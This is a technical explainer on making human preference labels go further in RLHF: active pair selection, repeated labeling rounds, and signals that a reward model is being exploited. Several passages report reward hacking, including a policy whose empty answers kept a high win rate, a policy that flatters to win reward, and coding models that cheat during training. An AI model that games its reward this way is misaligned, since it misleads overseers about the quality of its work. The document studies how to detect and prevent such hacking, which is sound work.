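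Two features of the experiment favored the winning method. The final test scored methods on finding the best of 100 responses, which is also what double Thompson sampling searches for. The reward model also trained only on the latest 3,200 labels, so older labels influenced it only through their lasting effect on the network's weights. That may have made passive sampling level off early, which would make the saving measured against it larger.

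### The tenfold saving reported in 2026

In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the largest saving so far. Their algorithm used fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary training with 200,000. The policy was a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the 200,000 training prompts covered topics such as writing, coding, math and science. They simulated the labeler with a reward model that was based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. This reward model drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry model, so the labels were noisy.

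They measured the win rate against the starting policy on 1,000 new prompts, using the probabilities from the same simulated labeler. They compared four algorithms:

- Offline training collects all the labels on responses from the starting policy, fits the reward model, and then trains the policy.
- Periodic training does the same in stages. After every 400 batches of 64 labels, it retrains both models from scratch on all the labels so far and uses the new policy to generate the next responses.
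- Online training updates both models after every batch. It samples 16 responses per prompt and sends a random two of them to the labeler.
- Information-directed exploration works like online training but sends the pair on which the predictions of 100 ensemble members vary most.

The tenfold figure compares the last algorithm with the first, so it combines the gains from continual updating and from choosing pairs. Comparing the last two algorithms is the cleanest test of active querying, because both update continually and choose from the same number of fresh responses. Information-directed exploration did better, and Asghari and colleagues conclude that updating and choosing pairs each bring a very large gain, but they give a ratio only for the two together. The separate ratios multiply, so if online training had needed 50,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000, updating would account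 for a factor of four and choosing pairs for the remaining factor of 2.5.

Periodic training can't explain any of the saving at 20,000 labels, because it is the same as offline training until its first update, after 25,600 labels. A developer who retrains every 25,000 labels or so shouldn't expect the saving that Asghari and colleagues saw at 20,000.

Some of the gain from online training may also come from more policy training per label. For each label, the offline algorithm trains the policy on one pair of responses, in both orders. The online algorithms use four ordered pairs for each labeled prompt and another four for an extra, unlabeled prompt, and they mostly choose the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest. Four times as many training pairs could improve the policy even if the labels were no more informative. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two online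 algorithms.

Continual updating worked only after Asghari and colleagues changed the training signal. The algorithm takes the predicted probability that a response beats the other one in its pair and subtracts one half. If the probability is 70%, the signal is +0.2 for that response and −0.2 for the other. With these signals, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues fixed this by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. A nudge of 0.05 would change the signals to +0.25 and −0.15. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

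The paper's most striking number is a projection that a million labels would do the work of a billion, a thousandfold saving. To get it, Asghari and colleagues fitted the same curve to the win rates of offline training and of information-directed exploration:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted to each algorithm. The win rate is 50% when n equals a, and b sets how fast the remaining losses shrink as labels accumulate. If two algorithms have exponents b₁ and b₀, the number of labels the second needs to match the first, divided by the number the first uses, grows in proportion to

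$$n^{\,b_1/b_0 - 1}$$

For this ratio to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b₁ has to be about 2.2 times b₀. If b₁/b₀ were 10% lower, the saving at a million labels would be about 430-fold, and if it were 10% higher, about 2,300-fold. The tenfold saving was measured, but the thousandfold saving is a guess, because the offline experiments ended at around 200,000 labels and the projection extends their curve by a factor of 5,000, into a range that nobody has tested. The formula also assumes that with enough labels every algorithm wins 100% of its comparisons. If offline training levels off below that, no number of labels would let it catch up, and the ratio would be meaningless.

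### Random selection from a current policy

A month later, *Random Is Hard to Beat* reported that active querying gave almost no benefit in online DPO, which trains the policy directly on labels for its own latest responses. Random and active selection used the same prompts, number of labels and amount of training, so the comparison isolates the effect of selection, unlike the tenfold figure.

The new study tested the rule from Muldrew and colleagues, which picks prompts with varied responses and then pairs with a large gap in implied reward. In the original experiments, which used models of about a billion parameters and GPT-4 as labeler and judge, this rule raised win rates by 1% to 6% on average over random selection. The new study used four newer models: Gemma 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen2.5 7B. It covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with 10,000 examples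 for each task, 625 training steps and three random seeds.

Three reward models of varying quality and three versions of GPT-5 took turns as labeler, and the win rate against the starting policy came from the same judge. Over the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17. With GPT-5 models as judges, it was ahead every time:

| Task | Policy | Judge | Random selection | Active selection |
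|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-5 mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3 1.7B | GPT-5 mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B | GPT-5 mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |

In two of these rows, the actively trained policy was slightly worse than the model it started from. The rule may suit these models badly, because a capable model is usually right about the confident pairs it selects. The researchers instead suggest that recent models need only a little steering and that fresh responses from these models are informative enough without selection.

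The experiments also tracked the average change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, to catch policies that score well with the judge but lose other abilities, which happened repeatedly. In one run with Gemma 2B, the policy's answers grew shorter until all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet its win rate was above 70%. On the harmlessness task, with two of the reward models as judges, Gemma 2B lost an average of 10 to 12 points of benchmark accuracy with random selection and almost none with active selection.

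The researchers conclude that active selection may make fragile training more stable. The evidence is thin, because with three seeds a single collapsed run can produce such an average. On the instruction task, the pattern reversed for Llama 3.2 3B with the weakest judge, where active selection lost 9 points and random selection gained 1. With Skywork as the judge on the same task, both methods lost 9 to 10 points for two of the three models.

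They also object that active selection is slow. A cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. This difference matters when a reward model supplies the labels almost instantly, but much less when people supply them, since 64 comparisons at a minute each take more than an hour.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Baseline | Labeler | Measure | Result for active querying |
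|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Random pairs, same number of labels | Simulated, without noise | True reward in robotics tasks and games | Better in about three quarters of tasks, worse in some |
| Gleave and Irving, 2022 | Random pairs from the same pool | Human | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | No significant gain at 4,096 labels |
| Muldrew and colleagues, 2024 | Random selection with fresh responses | GPT-4 | Win rate | 1–6% higher on average |
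| Ji and colleagues, 2024 | DPO on the full dataset | GPT-4 ratings in a fixed dataset | Average of six benchmarks | About half the labels, but no gain without pseudo-labels |
| Melo and colleagues, 2024 | Random pairs from the same pool | Human | Log-likelihood of held-out choices | 33% fewer labels on Reddit posts, 68% fewer on news |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues, 2024 | Two responses sampled from a fixed model | Simulated | Win rate of the best of 100 | Far fewer labels, with no single ratio given |
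| Asghari and colleagues, 2026 | Offline training on the starting policy's responses | Simulated | Win rate against the starting policy | Over 90% fewer labels, including the effect of continual updating |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat*, 2026 | Random pairs from the same fresh responses | Reward models and GPT-5 | Win rate and benchmark accuracy | Lower win rate in 17 of 27 comparisons |

The two 2026 results conflict less than they seem to, because their baselines differ. Asghari and colleagues compared against an offline baseline that learned only from the starting policy's responses. The random baseline in *Random Is Hard to Beat* used fresh responses from the current policy, so it already had much of the advantage that Asghari and colleagues count as part of their saving.

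Fresh responses can't be the whole explanation, though. Online training also used the current policy's responses but picked pairs at random, and choosing pairs by variance still beat it. A more likely reason is the quality of the uncertainty estimate. Asghari and colleagues used 100 ensemble members built to keep disagreeing wherever labels are missing. The rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* has no ensemble and can't tell a lack of data from a prompt that has many good answers. *Random Is Hard to Beat* also acknowledges that it tested only one rule. This explanation is still a conjecture, because Asghari and colleagues don't report how well their ensemble's disagreement tracks its errors, the measurement that explained Gleave and Irving's failure.

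The number and variety of candidate comparisons also matter. Gleave and Irving chose each comparison from 16 candidates. Asghari and colleagues chose from the 120 possible pairs among 16 responses, and Dwaracherla and colleagues chose from 4,950 pairs. Melo and colleagues searched a pool of about 92,000, where an informative pair is easier to find but a selection rule without a bonus for variety keeps selecting the same prompts. They suggest that such repeats, along with poor uncertainty estimates, explain why Gleave and Irving saw no benefit. Repeats seem a weaker explanation for that experiment, because drawing 16 random comparisons at a time makes it much harder to pick the same prompt repeatedly.

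The largest savings come from experiments with simulated labelers, which follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the reward model assumes, and never get tired or misread a long answer. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels were usually between 50% and 100% as efficient as simulated ones on the robotics tasks. On most of the Atari games, human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. These figures apply to labels in general, but switching to human labels could hurt active querying more than random selection if active querying picks the pairs that people find hardest to judge.

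All the human-labeled results for language models in the table come from one dataset of summary comparisons. One team found no gain from active querying on this dataset, and another found label savings of 33% and 68%. Neither team trained a policy on the labels it chose, so these studies don't show whether actively chosen human labels produce a better language model than the same number of randomly chosen ones.

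The choice of measure can also make similar effects look very different. *Random Is Hard to Beat* compares win rates after the same number of labels, while Asghari and colleagues compare the number of labels needed to reach the same win rate. Because gains grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels, a small difference in win rate can correspond to a very large difference in labels. Suppose random selection gains two percentage points with every tenfold increase in labels. A method that is two points better at every number of labels then needs 90% fewer labels to match random selection's win rate, although few users would notice the difference in the answers.

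## Combining the methods and deciding when to collect new labels

A developer can use all three methods in one project, choosing the comparisons with active querying and then training the policy with a reward-model ensemble and a small KL penalty. These methods keep a set of labels useful for longer, but eventually the policy's responses differ so much from the labeled ones that further progress requires asking people about the new responses. The developer has to notice when this happens and still have some of the labeling budget left.

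### What fresh labels add

A KL penalty keeps the policy away from unfamiliar responses, and an ensemble penalty lowers their scores, but neither shows which of those responses people would prefer. Developers can learn this from new labels and use them to correct the reward model on the responses the policy now gives.

More labels on the old responses may not help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that a reward model too simple to match human preferences everywhere can be wrong about the current policy's responses, even with unlimited comparisons from the reference policy. Suppose quality depends only on length, and a response of x hundred words has a quality of 4x − x², which peaks at 200 words. If the reward model can only fit a straight line, even unlimited labels on responses of up to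 100 words will produce a line that rises by 3 points per hundred words, while the best line for responses of 200 to 300 words falls by 1 point per hundred words.

Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old labels at intervals, weighting each comparison by how much more likely the current policy is than the reference policy to produce that pair. If the current policy is three times as likely to write each response, the pair gets a weight of nine. On summarization and chatbot tasks, this gave better policies than ordinary PPO or DPO, with no new labels.

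However, the correction weakens quickly as the policy moves further from the data. A few heavily weighted pairs dominate the training, and by a standard rule for weighted samples, N comparisons are equivalent to at most N × e^(−2KL) ordinary ones. At a KL of 1 nat, 20,000 labels are equivalent to at most about 2,700, and at 3 nats, about 50. Flattening the weights keeps more of the data in use but corrects less of the error. Reweighting may therefore delay a new round of labeling, but it can't replace one when the policy has moved far.

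### How much repeated rounds should add

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels in rounds. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round covers d/k, so its gain in gold reward is

$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$$

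Adding up k such rounds gives

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta\, d\log k$$

The first part is the gain from a single round over the same distance, so working in rounds adds βd log k. With β = 0.2, d = 5 and k = 4, that is 0.2 × 5 × log 4, or about 1.4 standard deviations of the gold score. If α = 1, a single round gains about 3.4 and four rounds gain about 4.8. Each extra round adds less than the one before. The second adds 0.69, the fourth 0.29 and the tenth about 0.1.

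The formula assumes that α and β stay the same, so the reward model in every round must be as good on the current policy's responses as the first one was on the reference policy's. Each round may need as many new labels as the first to achieve this. A developer who splits a fixed labeling budget across four rounds gets weaker reward models, at least at first. In this example, if the weaker models lowered α from 1 to below about 0.72 and left β unchanged, four rounds would do worse than one.

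It also assumes that distances add up across rounds, which they do if each round continues from the last policy in roughly the same direction. It can't hold for very short rounds, because it would then imply unlimited gains from retraining often enough. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail below some minimum distance, which they left for others to find. Extra rounds also don't improve the α term, so the loss from ordinary noise in the reward model remains.

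### Four rounds in practice

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the most direct test of repeated rounds. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labelers. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new reward model and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every setup with eight random seeds and measured quality on 2,000 other instructions.

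They varied what each round carried over from the previous ones:

| Carried over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, an equal-sized sample from all rounds, or everything | Keeping everything gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward models | Latest only, the mean or minimum of all, or averaged weights | Little difference with the smaller proxies, but the mean and minimum improved greatly with the larger ones |
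| Policy | Continue from the latest, start partway back, or restart from the original | Restarting was the most reliable |

When the researchers kept all the data and restarted the policy each time, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive under all three ways of handling the data. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth regardless of the method.

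Part of the improvement comes from having more labels, because a reward model that keeps everything trains on 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round. But the option that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons also clearly beat the first round, which had a training set of the same size. This is good evidence that fresh responses help even without more labels. The study had no run with all 4,000 labels collected at the start, so it can't show whether four rounds beat one large batch with the same number of labels.

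The runs that continued from the latest policy did worst. They overoptimized in the second round and didn't recover, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting the next round from the average of a round's initial and final policy weights gave steady improvement but didn't rescue the worst runs. The βd log k estimate also assumes that each round continues from the last, but it applies to rounds that each cover a short distance. Wolf and colleagues used a very weak KL penalty and let each round run far past its peak. A developer who wants to continue from the latest policy should therefore go back to a checkpoint from before quality fell, and otherwise restart from the reference policy.

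The first reward models in this experiment were probably poor, because they were trained on only a thousand comparisons and the proxies in the 2022 experiments needed about 2,000 before they learned much. Developers who start with a good reward model and stop early should expect smaller gains from later rounds.

### When retraining preserves the error

Labels on the new policy's responses don't necessarily correct the reward model's errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe a feedback loop in which the policy exploits an error in the reward model, the policy's responses make up the next training set, and the retrained reward model keeps the error or makes it worse.

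They start from the fact that the policy's responses affect the next reward model as well as the current score. Suppose the reward model overrates a response by 2 points. Once people have judged it, retraining should lower the scores of similar responses, so producing it now has a future cost. An optimizer that took this into account would maximize

$$\text{current score} + \text{expected effect of the response on future scores}$$

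PPO maximizes only the first term because it treats the reward model as fixed. The researchers add an estimate of the second term to the training objective. In an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this change gave better responses than ordinary repeated training. In tests with small neural networks, the feedback loop was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. Their theory assumes that the reward model has a single best fit to its data, which isn't true of large networks, so the theory explains how the loop can arise but not how common it is.

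The comparisons themselves can cause a simpler version of the problem. Suppose the reward model gives every response with a flattering opening an extra 2 points. If both responses in a pair open that way, the 2 points cancel in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the label can't correct them. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports such a case. In each round, the researchers used the best policy so far to generate four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts. They had GPT-4.1 rank the responses, added the results to the old data and retrained. Nearly all the new responses had the unwanted bias, so most new pairs contained two biased responses. Later rounds still reduced the bias, because these pairs diluted the ones in which only the preferred response was biased. But the policy also lost some of its improvement in win rate.

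It therefore makes sense to have people compare some of the new policy's responses with the reference policy's responses to the same prompts. If the new policy picked up a habit during training, many of these pairs will have it in only one response, so people's choices can show whether it is an improvement.

### Signals that the labels are used up

Rising disagreement among the ensemble's members is a signal that can be tracked without extra labels, but it is weaker when the reward already penalizes disagreement. In the PPO experiments by Coste and colleagues, disagreement rose much less under such a penalty. The policy then avoids responses on which the members disagree, but it may still find ones that they all overrate. A separate reward model that isn't used to train the policy is therefore a useful extra check.

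A small human check is more reliable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgments because a high reward-model score does not by itself establish quality. One way is to have people compare responses from two checkpoints, then compare one checkpoint's win rate with the reward model's prediction, which is the average of its predicted probabilities for the same pairs.

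Suppose the reward model predicts that people will prefer the newer checkpoint 75% of the time, but they prefer it in only 60% of 200 comparisons. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The policy is still improving, because people prefer the newer checkpoint more than half the time. If the next check gives a predicted 72% and an observed 49%, the reward model still predicts a large gain but people see none, so it is time to stop and collect new labels. Some reward models are overconfident from the start, so the developer should look for a gap that widens between checks. Telling a 55% win rate from an even split takes about 400 comparisons.

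Drift in output statistics, such as length or the share of answers with lists, is the easiest signal to measure when deciding whether to collect new labels. It also shows which features the next batch of comparisons should test.

A developer shouldn't assume that a new run will last as long as the previous one before reward hacking begins. *SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems and found that the onset of detectable cheating depended on the model's initial tendency to cheat, the training settings and chance. Sampling more responses per prompt made cheating start earlier. A simulator built from these runs predicted the onset under new settings more accurately than five real runs with those settings did. The researchers also used the simulator to choose training prompts, which delayed the onset by 96.6%. They didn't test rewards learned from human preferences,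 where reward hacking is harder to detect.

### Stopping when responses become outliers

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect reward exploitation during training without new human labels. It depends on a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. Training rewards InfoRM for predicting people's choices and penalizes it for keeping any other information about the response. The researchers found that responses that exploit the reward tend to lie far from the reference policy's responses in this compressed space.

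To measure how far, they collect the compressed versions s of many reference responses and compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The squared distance of a new response is

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$$

Dividing by the covariance gives deviations more weight in directions where reference responses vary little. If the reference responses are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution. With 128 numbers, D² averages 128, and only 1% of reference responses exceed about 168. The detector's output is the Mahalanobis outlier probability, the share of the policy's responses above such a cutoff. This share should start near 1%. In runs with an ordinary reward model, it stayed low at first and then rose sharply.

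They used this rise to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy against an ordinary reward model. The resulting policy beat both the one trained to the end and the one trained with a KL penalty in GPT-4 evaluations on prompts from AlpacaFarm and Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers had chosen the penalty coefficient by hand from eight values between 0.0001 and 1, so the comparison was reasonably fair.

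The test left out the harmlessness prompts, on which the KL penalty helped most. In the main experiments, the policy trained with an ordinary reward model lost 64% of its harmlessness comparisons with an InfoRM policy, and adding a KL penalty reduced that to 35%. On helpfulness prompts, the penalty slightly increased losses, from 59% to 64%. Early stopping was therefore compared with a weaker baseline on one of the two sets. The test also didn't include a run that stopped at a fixed KL, so the benefit may come from stopping early in general rather than from this detector.

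The method also works only in InfoRM's compressed space, so the developer has to train InfoRM on the same labels. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's features did not reliably match exploitation. Even in InfoRM's space, an outlier is only an unusual response, not necessarily a bad one. The researchers used GPT-4 to confirm that the outliers were bad, but they told it to look for repetition, excessive caution and irrelevant content, so it might miss a policy that had learned to flatter users. A sudden rise in outliers is a good reason to run a human check, but the labels may be insufficient even when there are few outliers.

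### What developers have disclosed

Developers' own schedules could help decide how often to collect labels. Meta's 14 stages for Llama 2 are one example, but they date from 2023. Anthropic's researchers used repeated rounds in 2022. According to Wolf and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers wanted to fix a reward model that was unreliable on high-scoring responses, and they restarted the policy from its fine-tuned version each round.

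A more recent account, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gives more detail about the labeling. The annotation took about nine months. Adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to the first labeled set brought almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs improved performance steadily. The paper does not cover how often to label an updated policy's responses, since the project built reward models mainly from existing pairs. Developers can use its figures to estimate time and cost, but they have to rely on measurements from their own runs to decide when to label again.

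### An illustrative budget of 20,000 labels

Suppose a developer can afford 20,000 comparisons and wants a general assistant. The numbers below are illustrative, and no experiment has tested this split.

| Use | Labels |
|---|---|
| First reward models, on random pairs from the reference policy | 8,000 |
| Held-out test set from the same source | 500 |
| First refresh, on the updated policy | 5,000 |
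| Second refresh | 5,000 |
| Human checks, 500 in each of three rounds | 1,500 |

The first batch has to be large enough to train a useful reward model, and 8,000 labels is well above the 2,000 at which the older proxies began to learn. Collecting the rest later sacrifices little at this stage because gains grow slowly with the number of labels. By the formula of Aouad and colleagues, again with p = 0.01, the ceiling with 8,000 labels is about 92% of the ceiling with 20,000. The pairs are random because disagreement within an ensemble isn't a useful guide to choosing pairs until the ensemble has been trained on some labels. A developer who starts from a good existing reward model could choose some of the pairs actively.

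The developer never trains on the 500 held-out comparisons, and uses them to measure the reward models' accuracy and check whether the ensemble's members make the same mistakes. The developer then optimizes the policy against the ensemble with a small KL penalty, saving checkpoints and watching the signals that need no new labels. When one of these signals moves sharply, people compare the latest checkpoint with an earlier one on 500 prompts. The standard error is about 2.2 points, so a win rate of 55% or more favors the later checkpoint. If its win rate is well below 50%, the developer goes back to the earlier one. After the round, the labels from this check can join the training data, because the next round has its own check.

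Each refresh of 5,000 has three parts:

- 3,000 pairs of the updated policy's responses, chosen by the variance of the ensemble's predictions, with a limit on similar prompts. These go where the reward models lack data.
- 1,000 random pairs of the same policy's responses, which can reveal errors that all the members share.
- 1,000 pairs that set the updated policy's response against the reference policy's, to test habits that appeared during training.

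After each refresh, the developer retrains the reward models on all the labels so far and restarts the policy from the reference policy, the combination that worked best for Wolf and colleagues. Two refreshes make three rounds in all, about the point where Wolf and colleagues' gains faded. At the Skywork team's pace of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, each refresh takes about two weeks. If labelers can respond within hours, smaller and more frequent batches are worth trying, since continual updating contributed to the large saving Asghari and colleagues reported.

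The second refresh should depend on the second human check. If people's choices still match the reward model's predictions at the chosen checkpoint, the developer can keep training and save the 5,000 labels. If the policy has improved but the gap between predictions and choices is widening, the refresh is probably worth its cost. If the first refresh brought no improvement, the developer should look at the disputed pairs before buying more labels, because the cause may be unclear instructions to labelers or a reward model that is too small.

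The exact split probably matters less than keeping some labels in reserve. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) found that a wide range of splits between example responses and reinforcement learning data came close to the best result, and that the range widened as models grew. That study covered two stages of training rather than repeated rounds of comparisons, so it supports this plan only by analogy. Starting with 6,000 or 10,000 labels instead of 8,000 would be reasonable. Using all 20,000 at the start is harder to justify, because the developer would have none left for the updated policy's responses.
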